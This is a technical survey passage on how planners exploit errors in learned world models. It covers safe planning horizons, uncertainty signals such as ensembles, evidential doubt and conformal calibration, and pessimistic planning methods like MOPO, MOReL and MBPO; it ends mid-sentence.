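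For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable stand-in for the true reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The newer paper adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It then shows by counterexample that the guarantee does not carry over directly to models. The counterexample has two states and three policies: one earns the reward in both states, one in a single state and one in neither. Every transition model ranks these policies correctly, so no non-equivalent model exists, and the guarantee's failure here poses little danger to a planner.

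Choosing from a finite set of policies can be safe. If the model's value error is at most $B$ for every policy in the set, the model correctly ranks any two policies whose real values differ by more than $2B$. A planner that compares 9,000 candidates is choosing from a finite set, although the search determines which candidates are in it.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a relaxed definition. A model is *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if it reverses two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides:

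$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi) > \varepsilon$$

Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next states over all states and actions. The *effective horizon* is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the largest possible return. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists for any set of policies if $h$ is at most

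$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and a worst-case error of 0.01, the square root is 20, so the safe horizon is $(2 + 20)/2 = 11$, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The formula follows from the tight version of the simulation lemma by Lobel, in which model error acts like extra discounting. The value error of any policy is therefore at most

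$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

Adding the two inequalities in the relaxed definition shows that the value errors of the two policies must sum to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them exceeds $\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. At $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $B = 11 - 11/1.1 = 1$.

Improving the formula requires further assumptions. In this example, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and a second state gives no reward and has no exit. Action A always keeps the agent in the rewarding state, while action B moves it to the second state with probability 0.01 per step. The model swaps the two actions. At $h = 11$, always choosing A is actually worth 11 and always choosing B is worth about 10, but the model predicts the opposite.

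As a rougher rule, $h$ should stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so doubling the horizon requires cutting the error to about a quarter. At a tolerance of 1, the exact calculation gives a safe horizon of about 4 for an error of 0.1, 33 for 0.001 and 101 for 0.0001.

Regret can exceed the tolerance. Suppose A is still perfectly safe, but the model gives it a 0.01 probability of losing the paying state. For B, the real probability is 0.02 and the model predicts just under 0.01. The model's error is still about 0.01, and the horizon of 11 still counts as safe because the model predicts a near tie. But the planner picks B, which is worth 9.17, while A is worth 11. The regret of 1.83 is close to the limit of $2B$ that Lobel derives for a planner's choice.

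The theorems also show only that a reversed pair exists, and a planner may never choose the worse policy of that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by how the optimized policy performs. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, hacking occurs when the best policy under the wrong reward does worse under the true reward than a reference policy does. A similar test for world models could use the behaviour policy as the reference. The planner in the feedback example fails this test because, with the wrong pair $(0.68,\ 0.1)$, its choice makes the state diverge, while the old controller keeps it stable. However, that example has a continuous state, and the exploitation theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions.

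Measuring $\delta$ is the main practical difficulty. The simulation lemma weights errors by how often they occur under a policy, but the safe horizon uses the maximum error over all states and actions so that it holds for every policy. If even one action was never tried in one state, $\delta$ could be as high as 1, which would reduce the safe horizon to 2 steps at a tolerance of 1. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 samples. A system with 1,000 state-action pairs would therefore need 2.5 million samples spread evenly over them, but a skilled operator's recordings cover the pairs very unevenly.

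The worst-case error also poorly predicts how large the reversals are. The paper compares pairs of models with three states at $\gamma = 0.9$, using only policies that pick the first action with the same probability in every state. One pair differs by 0.81 and has a largest reversal of 0.66. Another differs by only 0.64 but has a reversal of 4.35. The theorem's limits for these pairs are 8.79 and 8.52.

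### Shorter horizons for scarce data

An engineer can shorten the planning horizon without knowing $\delta$. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor that defines the task, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from a lower one, $\gamma$, that the planner uses. They argue that lowering $\gamma$ helps by reducing overfitting. At $\gamma = 0$ the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if the rewards are known and have no ties, the same policy is optimal whatever the transitions. As $\gamma$ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal under some transition model never loses a member and eventually includes almost all deterministic policies. A planner choosing from a larger set has more opportunities to fit the noise in its data.

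Suppose the data contain $n$ samples of every state-action pair. With probability at least $1-p$, the planning loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, which falls as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the cost of model error, which rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data. The best horizon therefore tends to lie in between and to lengthen as data accumulate.

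The bound is far too loose for choosing $\gamma$. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples per state-action pair, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $p = 0.05$ and all 1,024 deterministic policies counted, the bound is about 207, but the loss cannot exceed 100.

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues support the general pattern. They generated 1,000 random problems of this size and learned a model of each from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random actions. On average, the best planning discount was well below the true 0.99, and it rose with the number of trajectories. They found a similar effect in UCT, a tree-search method, with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulated trajectories. An intermediate search depth did best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000. To choose $\gamma$ from data, they fitted models to separate parts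 of the recordings and tested each model's policy in the other models. In the random problems, this came close to the best fixed $\gamma$ for every amount of data, although a small validation set gives biased estimates of a policy's value.

Uneven data weaken the case for a shorter horizon. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove that planning with a discount of $(1-\epsilon)\gamma$ gives the same optimal policy as keeping $\gamma$ and replacing the learned transitions $\hat P$ with

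$$(1-\epsilon)\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a) + \epsilon\,q(\cdot)$$

where $q$ is one fixed distribution over next states, the same for every state and action. The added part contributes the same amount to the value of every action, so it cannot change which one is best.

Blending in $q$ is equivalent to adding imaginary observations to the data. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one for every ten real ones, so a pair with 1,000 recordings gets 100 imaginary observations and a pair with 10 recordings gets only one, even though the pair with fewer recordings needs more correction. Rathnam and colleagues instead set the strength separately for each pair, with less blending where there are more data. Consistent with this account, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a lower discount helped more when the data were spread almost uniformly. For the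 skilled operator's recordings, a lower discount would apply the same blend to corner pushes as to face pushes, and it would not stop the planner from choosing a corner push with an overestimated immediate reward.

### The best horizon in learned models

In tests, planners that use neural world models often do best with a moderate horizon. In *ProWorld* (2026), a visual planner reached its goal in 66 per cent of trials with a horizon of 3, 78 per cent with 5, 74 per cent with 10 and 60 per cent with 20. *HaM-World* (2026) plans with CEM on simulated control tasks, and extending its horizon beyond 6 to 14 steps lowered the return on three of four tasks. The model's rollout error was lower than that of two rival models on all four tasks at 3 and 5 steps, but on none at 20. By contrast, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, and attributes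 this to a short horizon and replanning at every step.

Planners can fail on distant goals for reasons other than accumulated prediction error. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) rolled a model forward for 15 planner steps, and the model's error was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The planner looked just 5 steps ahead, but its goals were about four times further away. However, the test replayed recorded actions, so it did not measure the error on actions that a planner would choose. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the model with the least accurate one-step predictions of the three tested was by far the best at long-horizon planning, and the other two did worse than random actions.

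A planner can look further ahead with fewer chained predictions by predicting in larger steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a second model that predicts two seconds ahead in one step, while the ordinary model needs up to 16. The ordinary model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the second model was more accurate beyond about one and a half. The second model also takes compressed descriptions of action sequences as input, so the planner has fewer dimensions to search.

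The horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how much model error builds up around each state and plans further ahead where less builds up. In the block example, this could allow long plans made of face pushes but only short ones near a corner, if the recordings include enough corner pushes to reveal the error there.

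## Signals that a planner has left its training data

A planner cannot measure its model's error on an action that nobody has tried, so it needs a warning signal that it can compute before acting. For a linear model, $\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi$ provides this signal, but neural networks need a substitute. A good substitute is higher for predictions with larger errors. Its values must also match the size of those errors if it is to work as an error bar, and this is much harder to achieve.

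### Disagreement within an ensemble

The usual substitute is an *ensemble*. An engineer trains $M$ models on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights and often giving each a different resample of the data. The signal is the variance of their predictions $\hat f_i$ around the mean prediction $\bar f$:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\|^2$$

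The members of an ensemble make similar predictions where recordings are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same data, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. An ensemble of $M$ models takes $M$ times as much compute as one model, so many systems share most of the network and duplicate only the last layers. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute by using small predictors, and they use the disagreement between these predictors to filter out unreliable rollouts.

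The members of an ensemble can also agree and be wrong. If the error of member $i$ is $c + d_i$, where $c$ is common to all members, the variance of their predictions depends only on the $d_i$. In the example of the saturating motor, an ensemble of linear models would miss the saturation no matter how many members it had. With 10,000 recorded steps and noise of 0.1, the members' predictions for $x = 10$ and $u = -20$ would differ by only about 0.035, but all of them would be wrong by about 9.5.

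Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a five-member ensemble that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was 0.90, where 1 means a perfect ordering. But only 4.6 per cent of the real values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 per cent for correctly sized Gaussian error bars. Even at one step, the error was 8.3 times the disagreement. The members shared 89 per cent of their parameters, which explains part of the shortfall. Training separate members reduced the ratio of error to disagreement by a factor of 1.8 at 100 steps, but the error bars were still too narrow. The data came from one robot with one gait.

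### Randomness that looks like missing data

If each member predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, the ensemble's total variance has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

The first part estimates randomness in the world, and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Some methods that need less compute mix the two. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several samples from a single stochastic model and treats them as an ensemble. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) stops a rollout once such samples vary too much, which happens sooner after a collision. But if the outcome of a collision is largely random, more data would not reduce this variation.

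In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) used variance between samples as one of three warning signals for a video world model. All three signals rose whenever a scene contained a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by the typical amount of change in the task. The corrected signals tracked rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences, although these came from the same 200 tasks as the training data.

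Separating the two parts also requires a sound estimate of the randomness. In the robot model, each member's predicted variance shrank towards zero. Singh traced this to the training loss, which compares the real state $y$ with a random sample from the member's prediction. The expected squared error of that sample is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$ however noisy the robot is. The developers had taken the small variance to mean that the robot's motion was nearly free of noise.

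### Posterior variance

A *Gaussian process* starts from an explicit assumption about how similar the outcomes of nearby inputs are. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ expresses that similarity, where $x$ now contains both state and action. After recordings with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining variance at a new input is

$$k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between recorded inputs, and $k_x$ holds those between $x$ and each recorded input. With a linear kernel, the formula reduces to the linear one multiplied by the noise variance. A common alternative is $k = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$ for inputs a distance $d$ apart. With this kernel, the variance far from all recordings rises to 1, its value before any data.

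The posterior variance depends heavily on the length scale $\ell$. Suppose the nearest recorded push was 2 centimetres from the planned one, and the noise variance is 0.01. Counting only that recording, the posterior variance is 0.98 if $\ell$ is 1 centimetre but 0.16 if $\ell$ is 5 centimetres. Smooth behaviour along a face of the block would favour a long length scale, which then makes the variance too low near an untried corner. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance formula does not contain the recorded outcomes, so even a very surprising outcome leaves the variance unchanged. The exact calculation also takes about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as many recordings.

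A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights. The exact distribution is impractical to compute for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout makes many predictions with different random units switched off and measures their variance. A Laplace approximation draws the weights from a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. Both stay close to a single trained network and can share its mistakes. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both by replacing the actions in rollouts with random ones, which should raise uncertainty. In one world model of a simulated walker, both uncertainty estimates instead fell to about a twentieth of what they were with the real actions, even though each used twenty forward passes.

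### Distance from the recordings

Distance-based detectors measure how far a query is from the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the $k$-th closest recording, which requires storing and searching the data. The *Mahalanobis distance* needs only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the data. For a query $z$, its square is $(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$. The Mahalanobis distance works poorly if the data have a hole in the middle. If the operator recorded the block only around the edge of the table, the centre has a distance of zero although the block was never there.

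A detector that checks only states can also miss unfamiliar combinations, because a familiar state and a familiar action may never have occurred together in the training data. Including the action fixes this but requires choosing how to scale states against actions, such as how many centimetres of block position should count as much as one centimetre of arm movement.

A *denoising autoencoder* estimates density indirectly. An engineer adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to recorded inputs and trains a network $D$ to restore the originals. The best possible network makes the correction

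$$D(x) - x = \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(x)$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. The correction points towards denser regions, and its size serves as the signal. This takes one extra network and one extra pass. However, the correction measures the slope of the log density, not the density itself. If half the recordings lie 1 centimetre to the left of a point and half lie 1 centimetre to the right, the correction at that point is zero, even if no recording comes near it. Far from the data, $D$ is itself extrapolating.

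Hansen and Wang apply a related test to images. They decode the predicted state into an image, encode that image again and measure how much the state has changed. A malformed scene tends to change. But they found that their encoder can replace the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a familiar one, and this familiar layout may pass the test unchanged even though it is wrong.

### Evidence and the Lucid World Model

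Wen and colleagues designed their *Lucid World Model* to predict an outcome together with the amount of evidence behind it. The method applies to world models that represent the next state with categorical variables, each with $K$ classes. A standard model of this kind turns its scores into probabilities and mixes in a fixed share of the uniform distribution, often 1 per cent, whether or not the action is familiar. The Lucid World Model makes this share depend on the state and action.

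It converts each class's score into a non-negative amount of evidence $e_i$. With total evidence $S = \sum_i e_i$ and a constant $W$ for the weight of the prior, the *doubt* and the predicted probabilities are

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad p_i = (1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K}$$

Suppose $W = 2$ and the evidence for each class is the number of times it has occurred. If three possible classes occurred 6, 2 and 0 times in eight recorded transitions, the doubt is $2/10 = 0.2$ and the prediction is about $(0.67,\ 0.27,\ 0.07)$. After 80 transitions in the same proportions, the doubt would be 0.024. For a state and action that never occurred together, the doubt would be 1.

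A neural network doesn't keep such counts, and it can't learn them by fitting outcomes, because different amounts of evidence can give exactly the same prediction. Training therefore includes a second term that pulls all evidence towards zero. Fitting the recorded transitions counteracts this pull, but only where there are recordings. A separate layer computes evidence from each new image, and the model adds this to the evidence from the prediction.

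This mechanism does not fully separate randomness from missing data. Each class receives at least $u/K$ of the probability, so the doubt $u$ cannot exceed $K$ times the smallest $p_i$. The second term pushes it up to that limit. Wen and colleagues prove this for models that learn each state-action pair separately. If three outcomes are equally likely, the doubt stays at 1 however many recordings there are. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it never falls below 0.6. The problem is smaller with 32 classes, because a coin flip between two of them leaves the other probabilities near zero.

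Over a rollout, the model converts the average doubt $\bar u_k$ at each step into *trust* and multiplies:

$$\tau_k = \frac{1-\bar u_k}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\tau_k$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest doubt allowed. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two steps with a doubt of 0.4 reduce the trust to 0.37, and later familiar steps don't restore it. During policy learning, lower trust shifts weight from the imagined rewards to a separate estimate of the state's value. During planning, the model multiplies each predicted reward by the trust at that step. This makes a doubtful plan less attractive only if rewards are positive. In the block example, where the reward is minus the distance, a trust of 0.37 would turn a reward of −10 into −3.7 and favour the doubtful plan.

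The study compares doubt with seventeen other signals, eleven in each of two tests on four existing world models. One test opens a room that was sealed during training. Its score is the probability that a frame from the new room gets a higher reading than a familiar frame, so 0.5 is chance. The other test replaces the actions in a rollout with random ones and divides the new reading by the original. For the model DreamerV3, with a simulated cheetah in the second test, some of the results were:

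| Signal | Added parameters or computation | New room | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | none | 0.77 | 2.33 |
| Entropy of the prediction | none | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| Five sets of last layers | 52–62% more parameters | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| Three separate models | 3 times the computation | 0.21 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 passes | not tested | 1.04 |
| Laplace approximation | 20 passes | not tested | 0.88 |
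| Mahalanobis distance | 4% more parameters | not tested | 1.10 |
| 50th nearest neighbour | 240% more parameters | not tested | 0.95 |

Most rival signals scored below chance in the new room because it was made of familiar walls, which the models predicted confidently. Doubt ranked first for all four world models and in all sixteen random-action comparisons, though one lead was only 1.15 to 1.14. The ratio measures how much a signal changes on average, not how often it would raise a correct alarm.

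Other tests compare a model's uncertainty with its prediction error. Discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps at each depth removed 11 per cent of the error, averaged over ten runs, compared with 3.6 per cent when entropy was used to choose the steps. As one model trained on more data, its one-step uncertainty halved while its error fell nearly 25-fold, so uncertainty does not measure the size of the error.

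After training an agent to navigate a maze, Wen and colleagues repainted the deep half of a dead end without moving any walls. They then ran the agent twice with the same weights and random seed, once with a rule that made it turn around whenever doubt stayed above an alarm level for three frames. With the rule, it turned at step 24 and reached the goal at step 190. Without it, the agent circled in the room until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362. This is a single pair of runs, and the signal responded to new paint, which did not change the effects of movement. A larger test in Crafter, a survival game, showed a smaller benefit. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, choosing among imagined futures by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

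### How uncertainty should grow along a rollout

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds an independent error of variance $q$. The accumulated variance follows $P_{t+1} = a^2P_t + q$. After ten steps it is about $1.6q$ for $a = 0.6$, $10q$ for $a = 1$ and $85q$ for $a = 1.2$. Multiplying trust across steps does not account for this difference, so it can be too cautious when small errors shrink on their own.

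A learned model's errors also tend to repeat. If $a = 1$ and each ensemble member overshoots by its own fixed amount at every step, the overshoot after 100 steps is 100 times the overshoot after one. The ensemble's spread grows equally fast if each member continues from its own predictions. If the rollout picks a random member at every step, the spread grows only about tenfold. If all members continue from the ensemble's mean, the spread does not grow. The robot model used the mean, and when Singh instead rolled out each member separately, the share of real values within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

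According to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), picking random ensemble members also adds variation that the real system doesn't have, which makes later rollout steps unsuitable for training a policy. The paper's method, Infoprop, removes this variation, tracks how much model error has corrupted the data, and stops the rollout when the corruption is too great.

*Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan et al., 2026) uses a training loss that encourages predicted variance to increase with the horizon. This avoids equal confidence in near and distant predictions, but the right rate of increase depends on the system. For $a = 0.6$, the variance should soon level off.

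Models that predict in a compressed state space can hide accumulated error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied 50-step rollouts of Dreamer-type models on four simulated tasks. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar ones. Ensemble disagreement quickly fell to normal levels, while the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. The models also overestimated rewards, probably because the familiar states came from a well-performing policy. A running product such as trust would retain the high uncertainty of the first steps. But error also grew in rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout, so a product would have accumulated little uncertainty.

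Some methods use accumulated error to limit how far ahead to plan. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing upwards, *Certified World Models* (2026) calculated that one model was predictable for 82 steps. The best planning depth was 41 steps, and planning 164 or more always failed. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, derives a similar limit from the one-step error and an estimate of how fast errors grow, then rescales it using calibration data.

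### Calibration under a planner's choices

Error bars are *calibrated* if they contain the real outcome at the stated rate. *Split-conformal calibration* achieves this with held-out data. With 99 held-out errors, an engineer can use the 90th smallest as the error bar's radius. The real outcome then has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within that radius of a new prediction, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

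The guarantee holds on average, but errors can differ greatly between groups of predictions. *CondUQ* (2026) groups predictions of how a T-shaped block will turn when pushed. After five prediction steps, the standard deviation of the error was 6 degrees in one group and 99 degrees in another. A single error bar would be far too wide for the first group and too narrow for the second.

Rescaling must also depend on the horizon. In the robot model, Singh had to multiply the ensemble's spread by 6.6 at one step and by 42 at 368 steps. Using a separate factor for each horizon restored one-standard-deviation coverage, but at 100 steps the two-standard-deviation range still contained only 84 per cent of the values, not 95. Results were mixed on episodes not used in training.

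A planner breaks the condition that new predictions come from the same distribution as the held-out data. In the block example, an error bar of 1 millimetre covers the 99 per cent of held-out pushes that met a face. If the planner chooses only corner pushes, the error bar covers none of them, even though the model and the block are unchanged.

Mittal and Gupta measured this effect in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), using 192 recorded transitions of a robot arm. They calibrated a fixed world model mostly on small movements and tested it mostly on large ones. At the strongest shift, regions meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes contained only 55.0 per cent. Weighting each calibration error by how much more often its state and action occurred in the test distribution than in the calibration data raised coverage to 90.9 per cent. A classifier trained to distinguish recorded queries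 from planned ones can estimate these weights without data on the plans' outcomes.

The largest of these weights is the tabular coverage coefficient, which was about 20 in this test. After weighting, the 500 calibration samples carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 kept more information but reduced coverage to 83.8 per cent. The guarantee covers single steps and requires the calibration data to include every kind of state and action that the planner will choose. If no recorded push met a corner, for example, there is no corner error to reweight. If the planner uses the new error bars to choose different actions, the distribution shifts again and the weights must be estimated again.

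## Planning pessimistically: penalties, cut-offs and limits on the search

A warning signal has no effect unless the planner acts on it. Uehara and Sun score each policy by its lowest return under any model that fits the data, but searching over all those models is often impractical. Other methods need less computation. They lower the reward for steps where the model is uncertain, end a rollout once uncertainty gets too high, keep rollouts short, or keep the planner close to the behaviour policy.

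### Penalising doubtful steps

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong. They start from a mirror image of the simulation lemma. The version given earlier weights one-step errors by how often the policy visits each state in the real world, which the planner doesn't know. Swapping the roles of model and world gives

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d_\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\Big]$$

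where $\hat d_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy in the model and $V$ its real value function. The planner can sample from $\hat d_\pi$ by running rollouts. It doesn't know $V$, but with rewards between 0 and 1, $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The difference in brackets is therefore at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose an error estimate $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than $\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)$. Since $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average of $r$ under $\hat d_\pi$ divided by $1-\gamma$, it follows that

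$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d_\pi}\big[r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is the return that the model predicts when each reward is $r - \lambda u$. It is a lower bound on the real return of every policy, so a planner cannot find a policy whose penalised score exceeds its real return, however many it tries.

MOPO trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to maximise this score. If $U(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the model's rollouts of $\pi$, then for every policy $\pi$

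$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi)$$

One $\lambda U(\pi)$ is the penalty on $\pi$, and the other allows for the possibility that the model underestimates the return of $\pi$. $U$ should be small for the behaviour policy, because the model was trained on that policy's data. The chosen policy should therefore do at least about as well as the behaviour policy.

For the block, measuring the model's error in centimetres is more convenient than using total variation. If the real value changes by at most $L$ per centimetre, the penalty is $\gamma L$ times the possible error. Suppose the score is minus the final distance from the mark, there is no discounting, and later pushes carry an earlier error along without enlarging it. Then $\gamma = 1$ and $L = 1$. The model can be wrong by up to 0.1 centimetres on a face push and 5 centimetres on a corner push.

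| Plan | Pushes | Predicted distance | Possible error | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | six on faces | 2.0 cm | 0.6 cm | −2.6 |
| B | two on faces, one on a corner | 0.5 cm | 5.2 cm | −5.7 |

The penalty changes the planner's choice from plan B to plan A. Plan A leaves the block at most 2.6 centimetres from the mark, whereas plan B could leave it 5.7 centimetres away. If the model is right about both plans, choosing A leaves the block 1.5 centimetres farther from the mark than B would have.

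### Why pessimism is efficient

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) splits the regret of a planner that maximises estimated values into two main parts. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the error of the estimates along the path of the best policy. *Spurious correlation* is the error along the path of the chosen policy, and this error is subject to the optimizer's curse.

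Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last of $H$ steps. At step $h$ it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must exceed the estimation error at all states, actions and steps simultaneously, with probability at least $1-\xi$. In that case no estimate is too high, spurious correlation adds nothing to the regret, and

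$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Only the states and actions of the best policy $\pi^*$ appear in the bound. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same result for discounted tasks without a fixed end.

In the earlier example of 300 equally good plans, 10 of them uncovered, subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate reduces the chance of picking an uncovered plan from 99 per cent to about 17 per cent. Subtracting three reduces it to about 1 per cent.

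When rewards and transitions are linear in known features $\phi$, a valid penalty is a constant times $\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}$, where $V$ is now the matrix from the least-squares formula. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the resulting regret in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. The regret bound holds without any assumption about coverage, but with poor data it may be too large to be useful.

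### Ending the rollout

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) replace the graded penalty with a cut-off. They call a state-action pair *known* if the total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, and *unknown* otherwise. In practice, they train four models and treat a pair as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair sends the rollout to an absorbing state called HALT, which gives the lowest possible reward at every later step. The planner then searches this altered model as usual.

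With rewards between −1 and 1 and a known starting distribution, the altered model overestimates a policy's return by at most $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the search finds the best policy in the altered model, its regret is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $T$ is the step at which the best real policy first meets an unknown pair. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 181 if that happens at step 10, out of a largest possible regret of 200. At step 500 it is only 1.3. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, as data accumulate, no offline algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

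In tests on simulated walking robots, a planner without the cut-off improved at first, then often got worse after a few hundred rounds of optimisation. With the cut-off, it improved almost steadily. But the cut-off could not make up for poor data. On a four-legged robot, the return was 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same number of recordings from a random policy.

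Yu and colleagues point out that a graded penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to the region the data covers, while a cut-off ends the attempt. The reward after the cut-off also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in a similar way but gives zero reward afterwards. Zero is cautious if all rewards are positive, but in the block example every reward is minus a distance, so zero would be the best outcome available and the planner would head for unknown pairs.

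### Short rollouts from recorded states

The policy-training method MBPO limits how far model errors can build up by replacing a few long rollouts with many short ones. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *When to Trust Your Model* for an agent that keeps collecting data. MBPO draws a state from the recorded data, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from there, and stores the predicted transitions. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy and a value function on these transitions, and the value function estimates the return beyond step $k$.

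Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the new policy's choice of action and the behaviour policy's. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error under the new policy. For rewards of at most 1, their guarantee simplifies to

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_k(\pi) - 2\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $J_k$ is the return of an episode that follows the behaviour policy in the real world and then the new policy in the model for $k$ steps. Longer rollouts shrink the first term and enlarge the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. The guaranteed loss is then about 2,000, although no return can exceed 100, so the formula explains the trade-off but certifies nothing.

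The experimental evidence is stronger. On a simulated ant, MBPO learned as much from 300,000 real steps as its model-free counterpart did from 3 million. The best results on a one-legged hopper came from lengthening rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length. Janner and colleagues also found little sign of model exploitation, since predicted returns tended to be below the real ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) sets rollout length by the model's uncertainty instead of a schedule.

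### Staying close to the behaviour policy

A planner can also avoid unfamiliar plans without estimating model error at all. Let $p_b(x)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy would produce plan $x$. A *KL-regularized* planner chooses a distribution $p$ over plans that maximises

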